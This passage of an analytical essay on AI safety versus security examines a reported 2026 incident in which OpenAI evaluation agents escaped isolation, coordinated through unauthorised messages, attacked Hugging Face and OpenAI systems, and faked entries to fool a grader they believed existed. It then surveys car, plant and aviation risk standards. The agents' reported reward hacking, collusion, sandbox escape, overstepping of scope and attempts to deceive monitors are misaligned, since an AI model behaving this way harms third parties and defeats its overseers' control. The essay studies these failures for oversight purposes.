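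The most promising reply is that other bodies can take responsibility for harms without an attacker. Khlaaf and Myers West unintentionally support this reply when they argue that nobody can assess whether an AI model is safe in general, because safety depends on what people use it for. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no equivalent test covers every kind of vehicle. By the same reasoning, a medical regulator should be better than a national AI institute at judging the hospital's diagnostic model, because the regulator's staff will know which differences between patients matter.

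This only works if the regulator knows the job is its own. American manufacturers of medical devices left hacking out of their risk assessments until the regulator told them to include it. Bias could be overlooked in the same way if the AI institute and the medical regulator each assume the other is checking for it. Birtwistle complained that he could see no plan for who would take over. A government could answer him by naming a body for each harm it removes from the institute's remit and giving that body the money and legal powers to act.

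For some harms, it would be hard to name a responsible regulator. Financial regulators handle biased lending and transport regulators handle faulty cars, but people use the same chatbot for medical advice, legal advice and company. If millions of them gradually come to rely on it too much, or stop agreeing on basic facts because each sees different AI-generated news, the damage won't fall entirely within any one regulator's field. There may also be no single incident to report. The critics' argument is most convincing for these gradual, widespread harms, because a government that removed them from its AI institute's remit might have no other body to assign them to.

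## Is a misaligned AI system an attacker?

Misaligned AI systems were the doubtful cases in the count of risks that have an attacker. If such a system is an attacker, the risks it creates belong to security, and the methods that work against burglars and spies should help with misalignment too. If it is more like a faulty machine, many of those methods don't apply, and its developer should look for the fault.

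People argued about this for years with very little evidence. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, provided some.

### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued against the comparison with security in a 2023 reply to an interview with Yudkowsky. He saw no reason why intuitions from computer security should predict which kinds of alignment research will succeed. Most fields do well without a security mindset, and Pope thought that training a system to have good values was more like those fields. He also thought the security mindset would be a terrible approach to raising children with good values. Security specialists have opponents who look for flaws in their work, whereas a training process only adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its score and isn't trying to defeat anyone.

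The comparison with other fields is the weaker part of this argument. Most fields don't face anyone searching for weak points, so we can learn little from their success about a field that might.

One reader replied that alignment is such a field. The reader argued that computer security differs from ordinary software engineering because the system is "thinking back", so anyone with an alignment proposal should ask what happens if the AI thinks about it. The reader also suggested that Pope look into childproofing. This answer is fair up to a point, but Pope had been writing about a toddler's values, and a stair gate stops a toddler from falling downstairs without affecting those values.

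Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary that thinks, so the security mindset would be appropriate for dealing with it. But that applies only once such an AI exists, and his point was about the training process that might produce one. The reader accepted that training has no intent to trick anyone, but described it as a search through possible programs for one that scores well, so a designer still has to consider what the search might find. By then they disagreed mainly about how often the search would find an adversary, which is hard to settle by argument.

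Pope himself advised against rewarding AI systems for bad actions. He didn't claim this was easy, since developers often use trained reward functions and don't know exactly what those functions reward. Another reader objected that a system might first come across a particular bad action after training, when it is too late to withhold the reward.

Pope is most convincing about the design of training, and his critics about a trained model that can act on its own. People choosing examples and rewards need to ask what a model will learn from them, and imagining an enemy may not help much with that. But the two stages overlap in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of actions it takes during training.

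OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes an agent that was given a spreadsheet task during training in May. The task depended on online documents the agent could not reach, though OpenAI had not meant to make it impossible. The agent worked on it for a long time and tried unsuccessfully to get past the controls that kept it off the internet. Although the training process was not an opponent, it produced behavior that OpenAI's security staff had to defend against.

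### What happened in July

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent was a separate running copy of a model, with its own practice target. It had to break in through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet.

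The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by three researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research. It reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on public sale. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private collections of its code.

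Most of this effort went into impossible tasks. OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the required proof without breaking into anything, and they could have passed by handing it in. But they mistakenly believed that OpenAI had set up a grader to read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they began looking for ways to fool it. They hoped to find clues about the grader at Hugging Face.

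The two August reports differ slightly on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to understand the grader. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 seemed mainly interested in the grader and about 30 in solutions or other agents' work. The difference matters because a student who steals the answers can stop once he has them. The agents already had an answer but kept studying the defences they thought stood between them and a passing score, which is closer to what an attacker does.

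Investigators can judge what an agent "knew" or "wanted" mainly from its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. In the chains of thought that Wijk and colleagues read in August, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One wrote that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. This is evidence against Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models may not have considered their work cheating.

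A few agents did hold back. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to email a researcher to request access to a dataset, but first asked the other agents for consent. It dropped the idea after one of them vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

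These findings are less certain than the numbers make them look. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, for most of the reading, and they caught it making mistakes. They also agreed with OpenAI not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how the behaviour had arisen in training. Nearly all the public evidence on both questions comes from OpenAI.

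### An alignment failure

Many people in AI safety saw the incident as proof that developers cannot yet control what their systems try to do. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote that AI developers had long expected something like it and that the best scientists and engineers still didn't know how to prevent it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, drew a similar conclusion in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal view on Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

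The agents' chains of thought are the best evidence for this reading. Poor isolation can explain how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them carried on when so many had noted that the attack was out of bounds. Their training may explain that. OpenAI reviewed it and found that both cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and the training process rewarded it.

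The agents may also have learned to work together in training. OpenAI teaches its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they generalised from this to improvised channels. The research model was in training during the weeks when other agents were leaving each other messages.

This fits Pope's account of where misalignment comes from, since OpenAI rewarded bad actions and got a model that took them. It also shows how hard his advice is to follow. OpenAI says that it had patched the vast majority of the cheating methods it had seen, but that with so many training tasks, it is hard to make sure every one can be solved honestly. OpenAI found some of the cheating only when it searched for it after the attack.

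Heidy Khlaaf objected to the word "rogue", which many news reports used. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes her as saying that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function in a system doing the task it had been given. A critic quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* thought that talk of rogue AI let OpenAI blame the model for the company's own mistake. These are good reasons to be careful with the word, but if developers reward the wrong thing and the system therefore uses means they did not intend, it is misaligned in the ordinary sense of the term. Khlaaf and the alignment researchers seem to disagree less about the cause than about how to describe it and whom to hold responsible.

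An alignment failure doesn't explain why OpenAI took so long to notice, or why the model's behaviour depended so much on its surroundings. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. No one outside OpenAI has published a check of that figure. If the figure is right, the agents had no fixed desire to break into systems, and the test conditions were a large part of the problem.

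### An ordinary security failure

Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian report whose title means "Human error may have caused AI's unusual cyberattack", quotes several security specialists who blamed the test environment. Martin Boone said that an isolated environment should have no physical connection to the internet. Jake Williams called the incident a huge failure of control by OpenAI. A writer for the security company ESET's site WeLiveSecurity (2026) thought it inappropriate to attribute the attack simply to a rogue agent when people had failed to control the agents involved.

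OpenAI's chronology gives them plenty of support. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised messages and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after a service in the research environment failed, responders found that agents had taken it over. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were on the internet again through a different flaw. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity in its own systems until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

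The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* also blamed people, according to Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026). Townhall is a conservative news and opinion site, and its summary of the *Bulletin*'s article goes further than OpenAI's record. The summary says that engineers saw the model exploiting a weakness and let it continue to see what it would do. That resembles the decision in June not to stop a test. But by OpenAI's account, nobody at OpenAI was watching the July attack, so nobody there could have chosen to let it continue.

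Townhall also plays down the number of agents, describing them as one model run 1,200 times. This is nearly true, since about 95% were copies of the same model. But the copies divided up the work, assigned each other tasks and shared what they found. Wijk and colleagues think the copies reached several milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time.

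The security reading does not easily explain why anything inside the test environment was trying to get out. A gap in a barrier does no harm unless something tries to use it, and most software would never have tested OpenAI's barriers. If a company repaired every barrier but kept the same training, its agents would still look for the next gap, as OpenAI found when its early July repairs lasted about a day.

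Complete isolation would have prevented this attack, but it isn't a general solution because customers buy agents to send emails, install software and use websites. An agent that can do these things has some route to other people's computers. Security staff can restrict and monitor that route, but closing it would make the agent useless for much of its work.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's synthesis

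OpenAI itself concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. In September 2026, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried to say what should follow from accepting both explanations. Their essay appeared on AI as Normal Technology, a site named after their view that people should treat AI much like other powerful technologies.

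They agree with security practitioners that the incident was primarily a security problem and that OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions. But they reject the idea that companies need only apply 30-year-old methods to a new kind of system. They want more investment in AI control, meaning measures outside the model that limit the damage it can do even if misaligned. In their view, known control methods would have stopped the July attack, but more capable agents will defeat those methods unless research keeps up. They think extra money will probably do more good if spent on control than on alignment. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and to reorganise so that staff use the tools that already exist.

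This explains more of the record than either simpler reading. It accounts for the ignored alert in June, which a better detector would not have fixed because the detector had worked. It also fits OpenAI's finding that the automatic reviewer in its products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. OpenAI had a suitable control but had not applied it to these tests.

Their approach also has the advantage of working without a complete theory of why the agents misbehaved. People gave the agents a reason to break out and left them a way to do it, and removing either would have prevented the attack. A developer that is unsure whether it has aligned a model can still limit the model's access. Toner and Hobbhahn could accept this and still worry about what happens when the limits fail.

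Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism is the weakest part of their synthesis. They are reassured that misbehaving agents became widely known while still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. But they seldom tried to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reasoned a great deal about how to get past automated checks and very little about human observers. About 7% of the transcripts contained small faked entries, mostly obvious tests of a method for fooling the grader. We therefore have little evidence of how well such agents would hide from people if they wanted to. OpenAI took 11 days to notice these agents even though they hardly tried to hide.

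The synthesis also doesn't explain why so few agents refused. Narayanan and Kapoor might reply that good controls make this question less urgent, which is probably true for tests like these. The question matters more if developers give agents wide access to their own computers, because the controls would then have to work against most of the agents most of the time. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would remove the cause. Such an investigation could show whether alignment work deserves more of the money than Narayanan and Kapoor would give it.

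### The model as an insider

If an attacker is any agent that chooses its actions to defeat a system's protections and adapts when they change, the agents in July were attackers. When one of Hugging Face's automatic checks blocked them, they looked for another way. The definition doesn't require malice, and there was little sign of any. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face still had good reason to treat it as an attacker. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew where the attack had come from or which model was responsible, refers to "the attacker".

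OpenAI was in a different position, because it had built the agents, given them access to its computers and set them to work. For a developer, a misaligned model is more like an insider, an employee who abuses the access they were given. The comparison fit closely in July, when agents also attacked OpenAI's own internal networks. CBS News quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as calling this probably the most alarming event of the episode. The independent investigators did not examine the attack, because it fell largely outside the dates OpenAI had set for them.

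Employers have two main defences against insiders, and both apply fairly well to AI systems. The first is to limit access. OpenAI's report says that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication remain "as vital as ever". Before July, many of OpenAI's agents shared one set of credentials for an internal service. Separate credentials would have made it easier to tell which agent had done what, and to block one without blocking the rest.

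The second defence is monitoring, where the developer has an advantage over an employer, who can read an employee's messages but not the employee's thoughts. The agents in July wrote down their plans to cheat in some detail. They seemed unconcerned that a grader might read this reasoning, even while they were trying to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. A developer that punished models for what they wrote there might lose the advantage, because the models could learn to leave out the incriminating parts.

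A developer can also do things to a model that no employer could do to an employee. It can put the model through the same situation thousands of times to see how often it misbehaves, and it can retrain the model to behave differently. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all work with the research model and models derived from it. But retraining corrects only the faults somebody has found, and OpenAI had missed some of the cheating it was rewarding. Because OpenAI had locked the research model away, the outside investigators also couldn't question it.

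Other protections against insiders assume that people find it hard to conspire. Companies often require two employees to approve a large payment, because a thief would have to find a willing partner and risk being reported. Copies of one model may not provide this protection. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face took part in it. Many of them helped other agents even though this didn't benefit their own task. The vetoed email shows that one copy can sometimes restrain another, but copies share the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes.

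This is also a problem for developers who use one AI system to watch another. When GPT-5.6 Sol analysed the transcripts, it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The model reviewing the case did not explicitly call this deceptive. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the first had overstated how worrying the behaviour was, partly because the other agents had approved it. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that either reviewer had lied, but they could not rule it out. A company that wants an independent check on its agents would do better to use a different model and have people read a sample of the transcripts.

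Of these protections, deterrence carries over least well to AI agents. Most employees don't steal, partly because they would lose their jobs or go to prison. An agent's run ends whether it behaves or not. Some agents in July agreed to experiments that would probably wreck their chance of passing, and other agents urged them to do it for the group. One plan required a volunteer to accept "permadeath". Many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their score, so they had little to lose. Others hesitated, and at least one abandoned an experiment because it might have kept the agent from passing.

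The agents responded to incentives, but mostly to the score. They expected OpenAI to check for cheating and fail any agent it caught. That expectation led hundreds of them to look for a way to deceive the checker, although a similar threat keeps many people honest.

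## How car, industrial and aviation standards join safety and security

Older industries also have machines that can hurt people through either a fault or an attack. Engineers of cars, industrial plants and aircraft have mostly analysed these two dangers in separate but linked processes, rather than in one. Safety standards came first, because for a long time outsiders could rarely reach the electronics in a car or a refinery. Security standards followed as manufacturers connected these machines to networks.

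Most of the standards are voluntary, but two sets of rules are legally binding. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), makes cybersecurity management a condition of approval for new types of vehicle. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/203* (2023) is part of the EU aviation rules known as Part-IS, which require airlines and other organisations to manage security risks that could affect flight safety.

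| Industry | Safety standards | Security standards | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | ISO 26262 (2018) | ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Voluntary, but UNECE's regulation binds manufacturers in countries that apply it |
| Industrial plants | IEC 61508 (2010) and IEC 61511 (2016) | IEC 62443 (a series with parts of various dates) | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |
| Aircraft | ARP4754B and ARP4761A (2023) | DO-326A, called ED-202A in Europe (2014) | Regulators accept these or earlier editions as ways to comply with the law; Part-IS is itself law in the European Union |

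### A fault in the steering

Suppose a car has a motor that helps to steer it, and a lane-keeping system that sends commands to the motor over the car's internal network. While the car is travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway, the motor receives a false command to steer sharply left. The car covers 33 metres a second, so it may leave its lane before the driver can react.

ISO 26262 deals with faults. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that engineers first list the ways a system could malfunction, then give each malfunction three ratings in different driving situations. Severity runs from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for fatal ones. Exposure measures how often a car is in the situation, from E0 for "almost never" to E4 for "very frequently". Engineers can take many exposure values from tables that the German car industry's association publishes.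 Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures whether an average driver could avoid the harm.

The ratings determine how strict the safety requirements must be, from level A to level D, the strictest. Lesser hazards need only normal quality management. The standard assigns the levels with a table, but when all three ratings are at least 1, adding them gives the same answer. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. The false command on the motorway is S3 because it could kill, E4 because cars spend a lot of time on motorways, and C3 because many drivers could not correct it in time. The total is 10, so level D applies.

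The manufacturer might respond by limiting the motor's force so that drivers can easily overcome a false command on a straight road. Suppose the command is still dangerous on tight exit ramps, where the car spends 0.5% of its time. Exposure then falls to E2, the rating for situations that take up less than 1% of driving time, which lowers the total to 8 and the requirement to level B.

The reasoning behind the lower level is a multiplication:

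rate of crashes = rate of false commands × share of time on ramps × chance that the driver cannot recover

If faults produce a false command once in 100 million hours, cars spend 0.5% of their driving time on ramps, and drivers there fail to recover nine times out of ten, the crash rate is 10⁻⁸ × 0.005 × 0.9 = 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ an hour, or about one crash in 22 billion hours of driving. These figures can be multiplied because the electronics are no more likely to fail on a ramp than anywhere else.

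An attacker who has taken over the lane-keeping system may be able to read the car's speed and steering angle from the internal network and wait until the car is on a ramp to send the false command. The share of time the car spends on ramps then no longer affects the chance of a crash. A false command has a 0.45% chance of causing a crash if it comes from a fault and a 90% chance, 200 times as high, if it comes from this attacker. If the engineers assumed the car was always on a ramp, the total would return to 10 and the requirement to level D.

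An attacker can undermine other assumptions too. Random faults affect one car at a time, but an attacker might send the same command to thousands of cars at once. The severity scale stops at fatal injuries, so one fatal crash and a thousand get the same rating.

### An attack on the same steering

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) describes the method in ISO/SAE 21434, called threat analysis and risk assessment. Engineers identify what needs protection, describe how someone could compromise it, and rate the harm that would follow. They then work out the paths an attacker could take and rate how feasible each one is. The standard has no exposure rating, so impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. The manufacturer then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

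In the steering example, engineers need to protect the correctness of the messages to the motor. They rate how a forged message would affect safety, money, the vehicle's operation and privacy, each on four levels from negligible to severe. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), they have to derive the safety rating from ISO 26262. This requirement is the most direct link between the two standards. The security team uses the safety team's judgement of how bad a crash would be and judges for itself how hard the crash would be to cause.

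The standard offers three example approaches to rating feasibility but requires none of them. One adds up scores for the time an attack takes, the expertise and equipment it needs, the attacker's knowledge of the component, and the window of opportunity. The window of opportunity is the attacker's access to the car, which differs from exposure, or how often the car is on a ramp. Attackers who have installed malicious software may have access for years.

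An attack usually takes several steps, and there may be several ways to carry it out. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), which presents a tool for doing these analyses, rates a path by its hardest step. Where several paths lead to the same harm, the standard suggests using the rating of the easiest path. Together these rules give:

feasibility of the attack = max over paths of (min over the steps in each path)

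This is the worst-case reasoning of security specialists in a form that an engineer can fill in. A second approach in the standard ignores effort and considers only how close the attacker must get, with remote attacks rated as the most feasible. Here are invented ratings for two paths to the steering:

| Path | Hardest step | Feasibility by effort | Feasibility by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug a device into the diagnostic socket and send forged messages | Getting into the car unnoticed | Medium | Very low |
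| Break in over the mobile connection and cross to the steering network | Getting past the barrier between the car's networks | Low | High |

Suppose the manufacturer gives a severe impact a risk value of 3 at low feasibility, 4 at medium and 5 at high. If engineers judge feasibility by effort, the risk is 4 and they should fix the diagnostic socket first. If they judge it by distance, the risk is 5 and they should fix the mobile connection first. Two competent teams could therefore follow the same standard and agree about how bad the crash would be, but fix different things first.

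The remedies also differ. A checksum on each steering message would catch random corruption, but the car, like Alice, needs a message authentication code to stop forgery. The limit on the motor's force should help against both faults and attacks, unless the attacker can change it. Security engineers will protect the limit properly only if somebody tells them the safety case depends on it.

### How the two car processes meet

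Companies can pass on such information through a cross-check, which *SaSeVAL* (2021) describes based on a draft of ISO/SAE 21434. Safety experts compare the dangerous events in their analysis with the harmful outcomes in the security analysis. If the security team has found a way to cause a crash that the safety team hasn't considered, the safety team adds it to its list of hazards. Some outcomes, such as the theft of a driver's location history, have no counterpart in the safety analysis and stay with the security team.

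Other methods join the two analyses more closely. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2017) describes one called SAHARA, which starts with the safety analysis. Engineers complete the ISO 26262 analysis as usual, then list possible attacks and rate each by the resources and know-how it needs and by how critical its effects would be. Attacks that could violate a safety goal go back to the safety engineers. Another method, US², starts with attacks. Engineers decide whether each one could create a safety hazard, then use the ISO 26262 levels for those that could and a separate security scale for the rest.

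The order of analysis matters because people tend to explore most thoroughly what they consider first. Engineers who use SAHARA rate hazards before considering attackers, so they may take longer to notice a hazard that only an attacker would create, such as every car in a city braking at once. Engineers who start with attacks need another way to find hazards that no attacker would bother to cause.

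UNECE's regulation makes part of this work a legal duty. Before a manufacturer can get a new type of vehicle approved, it needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system. The certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must also assess the risks to that vehicle type, protect against them and test its defences. The authority checks the documents and arranges tests on an actual vehicle. After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and whether its defences still work. Its management system must cover the vehicles until none of that type remain in operation.

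UN R155 has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the car security company VicOne. It has applied to new types of vehicle in Great Britain since June 2026. VicOne also notes that manufacturers widely use ISO/SAE 21434 to comply. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval. They therefore have to pass the requirements on to the suppliers that make many of their parts, for instance through contracts.

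The regulation is about security, but safety appears throughout it. Its list of possible effects of an attack begins with the vehicle's safe operation, and its examples include malicious messages on the internal network and false settings for brakes and airbags. The authority's staff must understand both cybersecurity and vehicle risk assessment, and the regulation cites ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 as examples of relevant standards. The list of threats also includes some accidents, such as an administrator sharing data by mistake, so having two separate processes evidently doesn't require a perfect boundary between faults and attacks.

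### Industrial plants and the Triton attack

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, and IEC 61511 adapts it for refineries, chemical plants and similar sites. These plants usually have one system to control production and another to shut it down when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Engineers rate the shutdown system on four levels, according to how rarely it fails when needed. IEC 62443, the security series, also has four levels, but no formula converts between the two scales because the security levels are based on the type of attacker. The lowest level protects against casual or accidental misuse, and the highest against well-funded specialists.

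*Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), explains how to use the safety and security standards together. It gives guidance and is not itself a standard. It keeps the two risk assessments separate but places both under a broader assessment, where engineers can weigh one kind of risk against the other. It also covers joint work over a system's lifetime and incident handling. About five of its 30 pages deal with terms that have more than one definition, so vocabulary was evidently a problem.

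A 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia showed why plants need these links. The attackers used malicious software, now known as Triton, to reach the plant's safety system and tried to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. The attempt went wrong, the controllers shut down part of the plant, and investigators then found the software. No disaster followed, but the attackers had come close to disabling the equipment meant to prevent one.

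Their choice of target undermined the assumption that a plant's control and safety systems fail independently. Suppose the control system lets the pressure rise dangerously once every ten years, and the safety system fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If the failures are independent, they will coincide about once in 10,000 years. But attackers who can reach both systems could disable the safety system and then raise the pressure themselves. The safety calculation would still be correct for faults, as it was for the exit ramp, but it would be little help in estimating the risk from such an attack.

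It is less clear that a closer merger would have helped. The standards already linked safety and security before the attack. IEC 61508 acknowledged in 2010 that security could affect safety functions, and the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 required an assessment of the safety system's security. A plant also needs staff who will act on these standards, for instance by restricting who can reprogram the safety controllers and checking that nobody else has done so.

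### Aircraft and the Part-IS rules

Aircraft designers also follow one process for safety and another for security. ARP4754 covers the development of aircraft systems, and ARP4761 describes methods for assessing their safety. The effort required depends on how severe a failure would be. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy a large passenger aircraft to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. DO-326A sets out a parallel process for deliberate electronic interference. Security engineers take the failures identified in the safety process, along with their severity, and ask how an attacker could cause them. They can't use the one-in-a-billion target, because a long record of safe flights is a poor guide to future attacks.

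These documents deal mainly with aircraft design, whereas Part-IS applies to organisations, including airlines, maintenance companies, flight schools and air traffic service providers. According to *Part-IS is now fully applicable* (Papageorgiou, 2026), the last main part of the rules took effect on 22 February 2026. Since October 2025, a related regulation has applied to airport operators and to companies that design or produce aircraft. It is therefore too early to know whether the rules prevent accidents or attacks.

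Part-IS covers information security only where a breach could affect aviation safety. *To which organisations does Part-IS apply?*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), explains that certification under ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used security standard, is not enough by itself, because the organisation must also include aviation safety in its risk management. An airline might protect its customers' card details well, for example, without considering what would happen if someone altered its maintenance records. The rules refer to "information security" rather than "cybersecurity" because they cover threats to paper records as well as digital ones.

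Under Part-IS, national aviation authorities must manage their own security risks as well as supervise how other organisations manage theirs. They must consider the potential for a threat to occur and the severity of its consequences for safety, and identify connections through which they and other organisations could expose each other to risk. The European Commission's regulation lets them build this work into their existing management systems, so an authority can run one system with a security component or keep two.

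Countries have a similar choice about who oversees information security. By default, the authority that already oversees an organisation's aviation work also checks its information security. A country may give the security role to an independent body instead, but the two bodies must then coordinate so that nothing goes unsupervised. The law covers security only where it affects safety, so the two share a goal, but each country has some freedom to decide how far the same people should oversee both.

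The transition was awkward even in a well-organised industry, because the related regulation took effect four months before the requirements for the authorities did. Authorities therefore had to enforce rules on others before they had to meet their own. EASA advised them to be lenient during that period.

### Research on combined methods

Researchers have proposed much closer combinations of safety and security analysis than these standards use. *Cybersecurity and Safety Co-Engineering of Cyberphysical Systems* (Kavallieratos, Katsikas and Gkioulos, 2020) reviewed 68 methods, including nine that no earlier review had covered. The literature was so scattered that the one previous systematic review shared only seven methods with all the other reviews combined.

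In the systematic review *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević searched for work from 2012 to 2017, found 13,711 papers and kept 33. To qualify, a paper had to describe a complete method and evaluate it on a case study. Of the 33, a third dated from 2017 and only one was a journal article. Lisova and colleagues concluded that the field was still developing and that industry lagged behind the research because strict certification rules take time to change.

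*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 formal methods, including STAMP, the approach behind STPA-Sec. The examples they could measure had between 5 and 24 parts, and most only illustrated a method. The main exceptions were a realistic, medium-sized study of a pipeline and a realistic study of an electrical grid. Kolb and colleagues found no large case studies that combined safety and security, although there were plenty for each separately. A revised version, *Model-based joint analysis of safety and security* (2023), still found none.

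Most of these studies measured the same things as earlier work on safety or security alone, such as the probability of failure, the time an attack would take, or its cost. None of the 14 methods included a new measure of how safety and security affect each other. Only five could represent all the main relationships between the two: one depends on the other, they help each other, they conflict, or they are independent. *From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a later review of 213 publications, also found that these relationships were "not yet well understood".

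Half of the 14 methods combine fault trees, which are diagrams of how small failures lead to a large one, with attack trees, which do the same for an attacker's steps. This is harder than it looks because the two kinds of tree calculate probabilities differently. Suppose either of two independent faults could cause an accident, and each has a 10% probability. A fault tree gives a total of 10% + 10% − 1% = 19%, because either might happen. If an attacker could use either of two routes, each with a 10% chance of success, an attack tree gives 10%, on the assumption that the attacker will choose the best route. Anyone combining the trees has to decide which rule applies at each branch.

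Some researchers avoid the problem by treating an attack as another kind of failure. Kolb and colleagues point out that this lets engineers keep using their existing software, and that it may not matter to the victims whether a fault or an attacker caused a disruption. But merging the two this completely also prevents engineers from studying how a safety measure affects security, because the diagram no longer distinguishes faults from attacks.

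The proponents of one such method also suggested that an attack is very unlikely to do harm if it depends on several rare, independent failures happening at once. That is reasonable if the attacker has only one chance. But an attacker who can stay hidden inside the system might be able to wait for the failures, much as the attacker in the car waited for the ramp.

Researchers could test whether one merged analysis finds more problems than two linked ones by giving the same design to similar teams, assigning some to each approach, and counting the real problems each team finds. Many of the reviews instead compare methods by the industries they suit, the design stages they cover, and whether they produce numbers. None of the results described above shows whether a merged analysis finds more or fewer problems than linked ones. Walsh and colleagues' wargame couldn't show this either, because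 it had no comparison team.

Lisova and colleagues give a plausible reason to bring safety and security work together early. If each team finishes its design before talking to the other, both may have to redo a lot of it when their requirements conflict. But the teams could also avoid this by meeting early and often while keeping their analyses separate.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers could copy the practice of rating harm on one scale while using separate methods to judge the likelihood of accidents and attacks. When a company's chatbot reveals a customer's details, the customer suffers much the same harm whether another customer stumbled on them or a thief extracted them. Safety and security staff could agree on how serious that harm is, then estimate the likelihood of accidents from records of ordinary use and the likelihood of thefts from what they know about attackers. Each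 group could then check the other's work for anything it had missed.

The problem with exposure also applies to AI agents that search for opportunities, as OpenAI's agents did when they looked for a way onto the internet. Developers of such agents shouldn't lower a dangerous action's risk rating just because the opportunity to take it is rare in ordinary use.

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* explains that engineers will generally have to use the controllability rating C3 for a self-driving car, because the person inside may be unable to take over. For a potentially fatal malfunction in a common situation, moving from C1 to C3 raises the requirement from level B to level D. Removing human supervision from an AI agent should raise the requirement in a similar way. A company that lets its agent make payments without approval, for example, should demand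 stronger evidence that the agent will make the right ones.

UNECE's decision to examine the company as well as the product would also have suited OpenAI in 2026, when staff received an alert in June and let the work continue. An inspector who looked at how the company handled alerts might have found that weakness beforehand, but a test of the model alone could not have revealed it.

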